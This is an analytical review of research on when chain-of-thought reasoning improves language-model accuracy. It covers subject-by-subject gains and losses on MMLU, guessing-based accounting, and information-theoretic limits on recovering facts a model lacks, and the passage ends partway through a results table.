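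The finding about everyday knowledge and reading held up, since even the reasoning models gained at most 5 points there, but the finding about LSAT analytical reasoning did not. These questions are puzzles, such as scheduling six of eight students to give reports over three days when George can speak only on Tuesday. In 2024, GPT-4o gained only 7.8 points on them, and Sprague and colleagues classified them as soft reasoning. Prompted models gained little from thinking about these puzzles because they reasoned through them poorly. With thinking, Qwen3-32B went from 32 to 89 percent. The puzzles are arguably symbolic by Sprague and colleagues' own definition, because their conditions can be written as formal constraints. The general rule that thinking helps mainly with calculation and logic therefore holds up better than the original list of tasks.

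The change on GPQA is harder to interpret. In 2024, all 14 models scored between 18 and 29 percent, with and without a chain of thought, about what guessing would achieve with four options. Sin and colleagues later measured 49.9 percent for Llama-3.3-70B answering directly, so the original GPQA test was probably faulty. GPQA also mixes knowledge with calculation, so a gain of 21 points could come from either.

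Lewis-Lim and colleagues found even larger gains for distilled models, which learn to think by imitating a stronger model's chains of thought. One of them, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, went from 19 to 86 percent on CommonsenseQA. The distilled model had apparently become unable to answer directly, because 19 percent is no better than guessing among five options, and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B got 87 percent without thinking. Thinking only brought the distilled model back to a normal score, so its gain is not strong evidence that thinking helps with common sense.

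After each step of the chain of thought, the researchers also measured how likely the model was to give the answer it eventually gave. For instruction-tuned models on most of these tasks, this probability barely changed, which suggests that the model had already settled on an answer and was mostly justifying it. Reasoning models changed their first answer in 24 percent of cases and instruction-tuned models in 25 percent, but more of the reasoning models' changes were corrections.

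*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still recommends a chain of thought for tasks with a strong symbolic, compositional or multi-step structure. Multi-step tasks include more than calculation and logic, and StrategyQA is a good reason to include them in the recommendation. Its yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, require a model to combine facts but involve almost no calculation. Sprague and colleagues nevertheless found that a chain of thought consistently helped 10 of their 14 models on StrategyQA, and all three models in the table above gained 7 to 9 points.

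## Subject by subject: corrected and overturned answers on MMLU

Reasoning can change many of a model's answers even when the net gain is small. On ARC-Challenge, it changed many of Qwen-2.5-7B's answers for a net gain of zero. In a study that first appeared in July 2025, Yang and colleagues counted corrected and overturned answers separately for 15 models on MMLU and broke the net gains down by subject. On average, thinking raised accuracy a great deal in mathematics and lowered it slightly in law, history and political science.

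### Two prompts for the same questions

MMLU's test set has 14,042 questions. Yang and colleagues sorted all its subjects except "miscellaneous" into 13 broader groups. The 15 models have between 1 and 70 billion parameters and come from the Qwen 2.5, LLaMA 3, Gemma 2, GLM 4 and Phi 4 families, plus one early reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview.

The prompt for direct answers allowed only a single letter, with no reasoning or explanation. The much longer prompt for slow thinking asked for a thorough exploration of the question, including reassessment, reflection and backtracking, under the heading "Thought", followed by a section headed "Solution". QwQ got only the question instead, because it thinks by default. The models always generated their most probable next token and gave one answer per question in each mode.

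The researchers graded the two modes differently. They checked the letter given in each direct answer against the answer key. For the longer responses, they had another language model, GLM-4-Plus, find the final answer and mark it correct, incorrect or uncertain. A chain of thought that never reached a clear answer presumably didn't count as correct. If so, some of the "overturned" answers are unfinished ones, most likely from the smallest models.

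### The accounting

Let a be a model's accuracy when it answers directly, c its correction rate and o its overturning rate. The wrong direct answers make up a share 1 − a of all questions, and thinking turns a fraction c of them right. The right direct answers make up a share a, and thinking turns a fraction o of them wrong. So:

reasoning gain = c(1 − a) − oa

Without thinking, Qwen 1.5B answered 53.9 percent of the questions correctly. Thinking corrected 29.9 percent of its wrong answers, which added 13.8 points to its accuracy, but overturned 32.8 percent of its right ones, which took away 17.7 points, for a net loss of 3.9 points.

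The gain is zero when a equals c / (c + o), the break-even accuracy. If c and o stay fixed, thinking raises accuracy only when the model's direct accuracy is below this figure. The break-even is about 48 percent for Qwen 1.5B, whose direct accuracy was already higher, and about 91 percent for QwQ, whose direct accuracy was 77.7 percent. The last column below gives each model's break-even, calculated from the published rates. All figures are percentages except the gain, which is in percentage points.

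| Model | Direct | Thinking | Gain | Correction rate | Overturning rate | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9 | 50.0 | −3.9 | 29.9 | 32.8 | 48 |
| Qwen 3B | 60.9 | 63.0 | +2.1 | 35.9 | 19.7 | 65 |
| Qwen 7B | 67.8 | 71.8 | +4.0 | 36.5 | 11.4 | 76 |
| Qwen 14B | 75.2 | 78.7 | +3.6 | 36.5 | 7.3 | 83 |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5 | 81.1 | +1.5 | 33.9 | 6.8 | 83 |
| QwQ 32B | 77.7 | 85.6 | +7.9 | 54.6 | 5.5 | 91 |
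| LLaMA 1B | 35.1 | 35.1 | +0.1 | 29.4 | 52.6 | 36 |
| LLaMA 3B | 52.4 | 55.9 | +3.5 | 35.9 | 25.9 | 58 |
| LLaMA 8B | 60.3 | 65.7 | +5.4 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 70 |
| LLaMA 70B | 81.1 | 82.4 | +1.3 | 38.1 | 7.2 | 84 |
| Gemma 2B | 53.5 | 50.9 | −2.6 | 22.5 | 24.4 | 48 |
| Gemma 9B | 69.3 | 69.5 | +0.3 | 30.8 | 13.3 | 70 |
| Gemma 27B | 72.5 | 73.5 | +1.0 | 34.2 | 11.6 | 75 |
| GLM 9B | 63.8 | 70.1 | +6.3 | 40.0 | 13.0 | 75 |
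| Phi 14B | 78.1 | 84.1 | +6.0 | 46.7 | 5.4 | 90 |

The paper also lists the points each model gained from corrections and lost from overturned answers, but QwQ's row contains a mistake. It gives 10.0 for both, which would make the net gain zero instead of 7.9. QwQ's rates are probably right, because they imply about 12.2 points gained and 4.3 lost, a net gain of 7.9. The version published in March 2026 has the same error. LLaMA 1B's row is also off, by about a point in each direction.

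An earlier paper, *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), applies the same accounting to self-correction, in which a model answers and then revises its answer. Its confidence level is the share of right answers that survive the revision, and its critique score is the share of wrong answers that the revision fixes. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats both as constant over many rounds. If both are constant, accuracy moves towards the break-even figure from any starting point. With Qwen 1.5B's rates, it would fall from 53.9 to 50.0 to 48.6 percent and settle just below 48.

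Constant rates are a strong assumption, though. A model will probably overturn fewer of its answers on an easy exam than on a hard one, so these break-even figures may not hold for exams other than MMLU.

### Which subjects gain and which lose

These are the gains in each subject group, averaged over the 15 models, with the number of models that did worse when thinking:

| Subject group | Questions | Average gain (points) | Models that lost accuracy |
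|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,064 | +19.0 | 0 |
| Physics | 488 | +11.5 | 0 |
| Chemistry | 303 | +8.6 | 2 |
| Computer science | 312 | +4.4 | 4 |
| Economics and business | 1,461 | +2.3 | 3 |
| Philosophy | 1,841 | +1.8 | 6 |
| Geography and astronomy | 621 | +1.1 | 7 |
| Biology and medicine | 2,002 | +0.5 | 8 |
| Psychology and sociology | 1,581 | 0.0 | 8 |
| Engineering | 245 | −0.2 | 11 |
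| Law | 1,763 | −0.9 | 9 |
| History | 930 | −1.4 | 11 |
| Political science | 648 | −3.0 | 10 |

(The paper's text says that nine models lost accuracy in history, but its own table shows eleven.)

Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in why models make mistakes. They argue that in history or political science, a model errs because it lacks the knowledge. Thinking can't supply that knowledge and introduces noise, so it overturns more answers than it corrects. In mathematics, physics and chemistry, a model errs because it has to answer while still very uncertain, and thinking reduces that uncertainty.

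The Qwen models showed the same contrast on two specialized exams. On MathQA, a set of 2,985 mathematical word problems, thinking raised scores by 20.9 to 40.2 points. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, the effect ranged from a loss of 8.5 points to a gain of 14.3.

At least one model gained a good deal on MedQA, an exam that is supposed to test knowledge, so the range of MedQA results doesn't fit a simple division between knowledge and reasoning. This may be partly because medical exams test both. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) sorts the questions in 11 biomedical test sets into knowledge questions and reasoning questions. Knowledge still seems to matter more in medicine. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scored models' chains of thought and found that on four of five medical benchmarks, accuracy was more closely related to the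 knowledge in those chains than to the quality of their reasoning.

Results are also mixed within MMLU's subject groups. In economics and business, LLaMA 70B rose from 64 to 77 percent in professional accounting, fell from 83 to 76 in business ethics, and stayed at 93 in marketing. This fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that much of the gain on MMLU comes from questions involving an equals sign, though the model's 4-point loss in econometrics fits less well.

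Global Facts, a set of 100 general-knowledge questions in the geography group, is a more troublesome exception. If thinking only adds noise where knowledge is missing, it should lower small models' scores here. Yet Qwen 1.5B gained 10 points, Qwen 3B 13 and Qwen 7B 12. (The column headings in the paper's table of Qwen results are off by one model, and these figures are corrected for this.) LLaMA 8B lost 6 points on the same questions. With only 100 questions, no single result means much, but three similar gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that thinking harms recall in general.

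### How large the harm is

Thinking lowered accuracy in 79 of the 195 combinations of model and subject group, mostly by a small amount. Accuracy fell by more than 5 points in 17 of them, and 15 of those involve models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. The largest drop was 12.4 points, for Qwen 1.5B in political science. Phi 14B improved with thinking in all 13 groups, though only by 0.2 points in political science, and QwQ improved in 12.

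The small models also lower the averages. On average, the ten models with at least 7 billion parameters gained 0.7 points in law but lost 0.2 in history and 1.3 in political science. They gained an average of 20.6 points in mathematics.

Gemma 9B and Gemma 27B had the other two large losses, both in political science, so size isn't the whole explanation. Gemma 27B lost 6.8 points, about two thirds of it from one subject, security studies, where its accuracy fell from 76 to 64 percent. LLaMA 8B started lower in that subject but rose from 59 to 67 percent. If thinking did harm because knowledge was missing, LLaMA 8B should have lost more than Gemma 27B, since it had less knowledge of the subject. The cause seems more likely to be how the Gemma models handle these questions or how they respond to the long prompt.

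### The effect of the starting point

When direct accuracy differs between subjects, thinking can raise one score and lower another even at the same correction and overturning rates.

Without thinking, Qwen 7B answered 57 percent of questions correctly in mathematics and 77 percent in political science. If thinking had corrected wrong answers and overturned right ones at the same rates in both subjects as across the whole exam, accuracy would have risen by about 9 points in mathematics and fallen by about half a point in political science. It actually rose by 27.6 points and fell by 1.9. The different starting points therefore account for about a third of the gap between the two subjects. The rest has to come from different rates, which means that thinking is better at correcting mistakes in mathematics.

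In political science, however, starting accuracy explains much of the small loss. It probably also explains much of LLaMA 70B's losses. That model overturned a much smaller share of its right answers than the weaker LLaMA 8B, yet it lost accuracy in eight subject groups, compared with only one for LLaMA 8B.

### Model size and lucky guesses

Overturning rates fall steeply as models get larger. LLaMA 1B overturned 52.6 percent of its correct answers, while LLaMA 70B overturned only 7.2 percent. Correction rates rose much less, from 29.4 to 38.1 percent. Token counts don't explain the difference, since the 1B model wrote 635 tokens per question and the 70B model wrote 532. Yang and colleagues conclude that larger models are much more "prudent" when they reason but only modestly more "intelligent".

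Chance could explain much of this. On a test with four options, a weak model gets many questions right by luck, and it is likely to get them wrong when it answers again.

Suppose that a model either knows an answer or picks an option at random, and that it picks again when it thinks. LLaMA 1B got 64.9 percent of the questions wrong. Random picks are wrong three times in four, so there should be one lucky answer for every three wrong ones, or 21.6 percent of all questions. Picking again loses three quarters of these, or 16.2 percent of all questions. That is 46 percent of the model's correct answers, not far below the 52.6 percent it actually overturned. In general, this simple model predicts an overturning rate of (1 − a) / 4a. It compares with the measured rates as follows, in percent:

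| Model | Predicted from guessing | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | 46.2 | 52.6 |
| LLaMA 3B | 22.7 | 25.9 |
| LLaMA 8B | 16.5 | 17.3 |
| LLaMA 70B | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 21.4 | 32.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Phi 14B | 7.0 | 5.4 |

Real models have partial knowledge and don't guess evenly among the options, so the close match is partly luck. But the match suggests that overturning rates fall with size largely because bigger models guess less. Qwen 1.5B, the clearest exception in this table, overturned many more answers than guessing predicts, so thinking probably harmed it.

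Reordering the answer options can change many of a small model's answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight reasoning models answered 1,037 LSAT questions twice, thinking both times, with the options in a different order the second time. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 overturned 150 of its right answers (26 percent) and corrected 158 of its wrong ones (35 percent), so its accuracy barely changed. LLaMA 3B's corresponding rates on MMLU were 26 and 36 percent. The exams and models are different, but a researcher who saw only those rates could easily credit thinking with changes that reordering alone can produce.

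The guessing model also predicts a correction rate of 25 percent for every language model. All but Gemma 2B exceeded that rate, and QwQ and Phi 14B roughly doubled it. The correction rates are therefore stronger evidence that thinking helped than the overturning rates are that it hurt.

### Whether a direct answer is pure recall

An example from Yang and colleagues casts doubt on their assumption that a direct answer comes purely from memory. The model has to work out how many ways a mathematics department can assign 20 courses to 10 professors if each professor teaches exactly two. Its direct answer, 20!/2¹⁰, was correct. The model might have remembered the question or guessed, but it might also have done some of the reasoning in its layers before writing its answer letter.

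Newer models can combine facts this way. The blog post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* describes a test with questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of the two-step questions and 34 percent of the three-step questions right. The questions used facts the models could already recall, so most errors came from failing to combine them.

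If direct answers include some reasoning, the study's claim that larger models improve more in knowledge than in reasoning doesn't follow. Qwen 32B's direct accuracy was 25.6 points higher than Qwen 1.5B's. Yang and colleagues count the whole gain as knowledge, but some of it could be better reasoning within a single pass.

The researchers also measured how similarly each layer of two of the models, Qwen 7B and LLaMA 8B, represented the question under the two prompts. The representations were similar in the early layers and diverged in the later ones, which they interpret as knowledge retrieval happening first and reasoning after it. The result is weak support for the two-phase theory. One prompt calls for a single letter and the other for a long text, so the later layers might differ only because the model is preparing a different kind of response.

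Models may also disobey an instruction not to think. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested four recent models on MMLU and found that they were least likely to comply in science and mathematics, even though their accuracy was highest there. If a study scores these responses as direct answers, it will understate the benefit of thinking in those subjects. Yang and colleagues' study could instead overstate it, because any response longer than one letter was presumably marked wrong.

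In one of the paper's smaller experiments, thinking also made Qwen 7B much harder to mislead. The experiment added a false hint to the mathematics questions, such as "The correct answer seems to be B." The model's direct accuracy dropped from 57 to 26 percent, but its accuracy with thinking dropped only from 85 to 78 percent. The experiment didn't include history or law questions, so it doesn't show whether thinking gives the same protection there.

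### How much could be chance

Several of the losses are too small to tell from chance. Both modes answer the same questions, so only those that one mode gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gain. If these make up a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the gain is about 1.8 points on the 648 political science questions and 2.9 points on the 245 engineering questions. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only for losses of at least about 3.5 points in political science or 5.6 in engineering. Gemma 27B's loss of 6.8 points in political science is large enough, but Qwen 7B's loss of 1.9 points could be due to chance.

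Averaging over 15 models strengthens the evidence somewhat. If we treat each model as a separate trial, the average is 2.6 standard errors below zero for political science, 1.8 for history and less than one for law. These figures overstate the evidence, because the models answered the same questions and many belong to the same family. The loss in political science is probably real for this set of models, but the loss in law could easily be zero.

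*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing paired differences with their standard errors, which Yang and colleagues' tables leave out. Pairing makes smaller effects detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that a 10-point difference is more significant when both sets of answers are to the same questions.

### Larger models and open questions

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no model with more than 100 billion parameters and used only multiple-choice questions. Other studies cover some of what they left out.

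Ku compared two leading models of 2025 on the same 1,037 LSAT questions with thinking on and off. Thinking corrected 38 of GPT-5's answers and overturned 3, and it corrected 33 of Claude Opus 4's and overturned 7. Each model lost less than 1 percent of its correct answers. On the 404 reading comprehension questions, though, thinking corrected 5 of Claude Opus 4's answers and overturned 4, so its score barely changed. The LSAT provides the information needed for each answer, so these results show that large models can think while overturning few correct answers, but they don't show whether this holds for factual questions.

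Aggarwal and colleagues come closer with their easy general questions, some of which are about law and history. They tested the differences for statistical significance and found little evidence that thinking harmed Qwen3 models. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B got 1.9 percent of the easy half wrong, so it can't have overturned more than about 2 percent of its correct answers. But another model always got the general questions right, and models are unlikely to overturn answers they give that consistently.

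On harder factual questions, the effect of thinking varies widely among large models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, some of them far larger than any in Yang and colleagues' study. Thinking raised accuracy in 18 pairs, with an average gain of 2.3 points over all 30. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11.0, largely because it declined to answer more often. Large models therefore don't always gain from thinking, but the positive average suggests that thinking doesn't generally damage factual recall.

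Thinking also overturns correct answers outside multiple choice. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared the correctness of Qwen3 models' answers to TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, with thinking off and on. In models of several sizes, thinking corrected some answers and overturned others. Lucky guesses are much rarer without answer options, so guessing is a less plausible explanation here. The paper also explains the overturned answers differently from Yang and colleagues. It infers from the chains of thought that the model often had the right fact but with low confidence, and that the longer it thought, the more it confused names or followed unsupported associations.

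## The case that thinking cannot supply missing facts

Yang and colleagues explained the losses in history and political science by arguing that thinking can't supply knowledge a model lacks. Zhao and colleagues make a more general version of this argument, first published in September 2025 and revised in 2026. They support it with an experiment in which models thought for longer and longer about factual questions, and with a theorem about what any amount of thinking can achieve.

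### Fourteen models and three tests

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models on random samples of 800 questions from SimpleQA and 600 from FACTS Parametric, and on all 824 questions in FRAMES. None of the models could search. The researchers tested each model with increasing amounts of thinking and had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers. When they checked 300 grades by hand, they disagreed with two.

Twelve of the models showed no consistent gain in accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many thinking tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed on any test. Claude Sonnet 4 thought for nearly three times as long and gained less than 2 points. The researchers made Qwen3-14B keep thinking by adding "Wait", and its accuracy went up and down without a trend.

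GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but they are among these twelve because high effort added nothing more. The experiment is good evidence against large gains from extra effort, but it could have missed small ones. If changing the effort level changes whether the answer is right on a tenth of 800 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, so a real gain of 1 or 2 points would look like noise.

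The two exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their budgets rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, and nothing more at 2,048. This was mainly because the smallest budgets had cut their reasoning short. One FRAMES question asks who would have been Prime Minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, the summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking ends just after the model works out a birth year of 1958, and the model answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, the model also worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968, and it correctly answered Harold Wilson.

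Zhao and colleagues also tried spending the computation on more answers instead of longer ones. They sampled up to 15 answers per question from five models and took the most common one. This took o3-mini more than 15 times as many tokens and left its accuracy unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about 4 points on SimpleQA, the best result of the five. (Longer thinking and repeated sampling did change how often models declined to answer, and so how often they were wrong.)

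### Plateaus in newer models and in medicine

Newer models also gain little from the last step up in effort. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 percent right at its maximum setting and 67 percent at the next one down. On the previous version, *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5.5 got 57 and 56 percent at its two highest settings. These figures cover only the top settings, so the models might have gained much more from low to medium effort and then levelled off.

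In medicine, the gains last longer before they stop. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *m1*, trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions, using chains of thought from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, then varied the thinking budget. Accuracy rose up to about 4,000 tokens and could fall after that. Adding "Wait" did little for overall scores. After reading the failures, the researchers concluded that the models lacked medical knowledge and that more thinking could not make up for it.

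After training on the same 1,000 questions, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 68.2 percent across the medical tests, compared with 57.8 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's richer knowledge, but larger models usually reason better too, so this comparison can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of reasoning.

*m1*'s peak at 4,000 tokens may not be general. In *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning* (2025), accuracy rose with the logarithm of the thinking budget across model families, so each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. On such a curve, accuracy keeps rising, but going from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens adds only about as much as going from 250 to 500.

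A plateau in accuracy doesn't show that facts are missing, either, since models can evidently stop benefiting from extra thinking for other reasons. In MemoReason, the prompt contained the facts the model needed. Tighidet and colleagues still found that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on reasoning questions about the original texts rose only from 90.8 percent at low effort to 94.3 at medium, then slipped to 92.7 at high. The model had little room to improve, but that doesn't explain why its accuracy fell at high effort.

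### Facts that nothing else implies

The theorem gives a reason to expect a plateau on questions about arbitrary facts, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* as facts that follow no pattern a model could learn. Their main example is birthdays. A person's birthday can't be worked out from anything else about them, and for every right date there are 364 wrong ones. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

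A model is most likely to lack such a fact when the fact is rare. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower bound on the errors of a model that has completed only the first stage of training, learning to continue text. Roughly, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Famous birthdays such as Einstein's appear many times, and large models seldom get them wrong.

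Zhao and colleagues formalize this idea by assuming that each question has a finite list of possible answers, all equally likely to be correct, and that knowing the correct answers to other questions does not help identify the correct one.

### From the truth to the answer

The theorem then follows from how a model produces an answer:

1. The correct answer, A, can influence the training text, and through it the model's weights.
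2. After training, the weights stay fixed while the model answers questions.
3. The transcript, T, includes everything the model writes while thinking. It depends only on the question, the weights and chance.
4. The final answer, R, depends only on the question, the transcript and chance.

These dependencies form the chain A → model → T → R, so the truth can affect the answer only through the model's weights. If a model never saw a person's birthday, thinking longer cannot supply it, because the model is working from its own output, which contains no new information about the date.

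Information theory measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. One bit is enough to halve a list of equally likely possibilities. The mutual information I(A; R) is the number of bits that the final answer reveals, on average, about the correct one. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, rules out any increase along a chain like this:

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; model)

*Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) states the rule informally: "you cannot know what has been forgotten before you heard about it."

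The proof covers any method that uses nothing outside the model, not just a single long chain of thought. Such a method may question the model many times, choose each question based on earlier replies, take a vote among the answers, or inspect the probabilities the model assigns to tokens.

### A question with 1,024 possible answers

Fano's inequality, which the information theorist Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, converts a limit on information into a limit on accuracy. If a question has m equally likely answers and the model contains I bits about which is correct, then:

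error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, so singling one out takes 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If the model contains no information about the answer, its error rate is at least 1 − 1/10, or 90 percent. If it contains 3 bits, the error rate is at least 1 − 4/10, or 60 percent. More thinking cannot bring the error rate below these figures.

The true minimum error rate is often much higher than the bound. A model with no information can only guess, and a guess among 1,024 answers is wrong 99.9 percent of the time. The bound is loose here because the 1 in the formula allows a full bit for uncertainty about whether the answer is right, when there is hardly any such uncertainty about a guess that is almost certainly wrong.

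The same number of bits can also be worth very different amounts of accuracy, as these cases show:

| What the model contains | Bits | Minimum error from the bound | True minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 90% | 99.9% |
| A shortlist of 128 equally likely answers | 3 | 60% | 99.2% |
| One answer with a 40 percent chance of being right, all others equally likely | about 3 | 60% | 60% |
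| The correct answer | 10 | 0% | 0% |

The bound is nearly useless when a question has few possible answers. With four options, it allows a model with no information about the answer to be right half the time, while guessing would succeed only a quarter of the time. The theorem therefore does little to explain MMLU results.

Possible answers are also rarely equally likely. If 90 percent of the people on a list were born in London, a model could answer "London" every time and be right 90 percent of the time without storing anyone's birthplace. Zhao and colleagues extend the bound to such cases, where it weakens as one answer becomes more likely than the rest. They consider the theorem most relevant when many answers are about equally plausible.

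### What the theorem leaves open

The limit is the same for direct answers and long chains of thought. The theorem doesn't show how far below the limit direct answers fall, so it can't rule out a large gain from thinking. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA doubled between no thinking and low effort, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the weights presumably already contained the facts that the direct answers failed to use.

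Mutual information counts all the information in the weights, however hard it is to extract. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) describes the data-processing inequality as very unintuitive in practice for this reason. BERT, an early language model, turns a sentence into lists of numbers that add no information, yet other programs do much better with the numbers than with the sentence. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) concludes that more computation can improve access to information without exceeding the limit.

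Sometimes a model has learned the facts it needs to answer a question, but only separately. *Why think step by step?* (2023) uses the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's pages on countries name their capitals, and its pages on cities describe their climates, but a country's page rarely describes its capital's climate. A model trained on these pages may have both facts and still do better if it writes down "Paris" first.

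Contrary to the assumption, one real fact can also be a clue to another. One SimpleQA question asks in what year John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist born in 1943, became a fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society (the answer is 1993). A model that has never stored the date can still rule out the 1950s, and could narrow the range further by recalling when Mylopoulos did the work that earned the fellowship. This probably won't identify the exact year, but it makes a guess more likely to be right.

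The largest gap is that Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how much information the models contained about each question. The theorem explains the plateau only if that amount was small, but Calderon and colleagues find that frontier models store most of the facts they tested. If the models do store the facts, accuracy may level off because longer thinking doesn't help them recall the rest.

### Information-limited and compute-limited questions

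Zhao and colleagues call a question information-limited for a model that has too little information about the answer, in which case more computation alone can't help. A question about an unfamiliar person's birthday is an example. They call a question compute-limited if the model has enough information but hasn't fully extracted or used it. The question about Princess Diana was compute-limited for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the dates of the Prime Ministers but needed more tokens to apply them.

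Many questions require both factual recall and reasoning. Thinking can help a model connect the year of Picasso's death with a Pink Floyd album, but not if the model never stored the year.

The same question can also be compute-limited for one model and information-limited for another. On SimpleQA, thinking helped GPT-5 but not Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 had useful information it didn't fully use when answering directly, and that the small Qwen models may not have had enough.

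This is plausible but close to circular. If researchers judge whether the information was there by whether thinking helped, no result could count against the theory. A real test has to vary the available information and the amount of thinking separately.

### More thinking with and without search

Zhao and colleagues attempted such a test with GPT-5 mini and 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 very difficult questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. The answer to one question is the title of a 1980s animated film. The only clues are that a 2023 article analyzes the film's allegorical theme and that someone with the same name as the article's author once received a certain architecture medal.

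When GPT-5 mini could search, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 percent and cut its wrong answers from 16.6 to 8.0 percent. Without search, its accuracy stayed flat and its wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points as its use of thinking tokens increased nearly 20-fold.

The result without search is what the theory predicts. The result with search is harder to interpret, because a model that thinks for longer also searches more. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B with a good search tool and found that its accuracy rose from 13.4 percent at low effort to 34.6 percent at high effort. But its searches per question also rose, from about 2 to 24, and the share of relevant documents it found rose from 17 to 49 percent. The gain therefore doesn't show what thinking adds when the information stays the same.

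Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, all the relevant documents at the start. It answered 93.5 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 35.4 percent when it had to find them itself with the same good search tool. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in finding the documents. The GPT-5 mini experiment is good evidence that thinking helps a model search, but weaker evidence that long thinking helps once the model has the information. A cleaner test would supply the same documents at every effort level. MemoReason comes close to this, and there extra effort raised scores by only a few points.

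Search results can also make answers worse. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SEALQA*, wrote questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful pages. On 254 of these questions, DeepSeek-R1 got 22.4 percent right without search and 11.0 percent right with search results in its prompt. Adding pages can't reduce the information available, so the model must have made worse use of what it had. On the hardest 111 questions, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series models often stopped improving early as their reasoning effort increased, and sometimes got worse.

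### Subject as a rough guide

On this view, thinking helps when a model has the information a question needs, or can look it up, but hasn't yet used it. The numbers in a multiplication problem determine its answer, so a model that knows how to multiply needs only enough steps to work it out. But a model can't work out who won an award from the award's name and the year. This difference could produce much of the pattern across subjects on MMLU, though a question's subject is only a rough guide to whether thinking will help.

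The information-based theory makes different predictions from Sprague and colleagues' account when a question is unusual for its subject. The question of who first proved an obscure theorem is about mathematics, but thinking shouldn't help a model that never stored the name. Thinking should help with a question that needs no calculation if the model has the relevant facts but hasn't combined them. The gains on StrategyQA therefore fit the information-based theory better than one based on calculation and logic.

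## The case that thinking recovers stored facts

A model that answers directly may recall far fewer facts than its weights store. To measure this gap, Calderon and colleagues tested encoding and recall separately in a study published in February 2026. A month later, Gekhman and colleagues published experiments on why thinking would help a model recall a single fact. Two researchers worked on both studies, so the results aren't fully independent.

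### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. It contains 2,150 facts, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

- Two questions test encoding. In one, the model sees the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name should come and has to continue it. In the other, it sees nearly the same text, followed by a question about who the bassist was.
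- Four questions test recall, without the Wikipedia text. Two ask for the bassist. The other two are reversed and ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking on and eight times with it off. The grade for a question is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. This excludes refusals and partly correct answers, which were rare.

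A fact counts as encoded if the model's grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions. This test uses only answers given with thinking off, because a model with thinking on might work out the fact instead of reproducing it. A fact counts as known if the model's grade is above 0.5 on all four recall questions.

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

These are the results for seven of the models, as percentages of all facts. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of encoded but not directly known facts that thinking recovered.

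| Model | Encoded | Known directly | Known only with thinking | Not known either way | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 64 |
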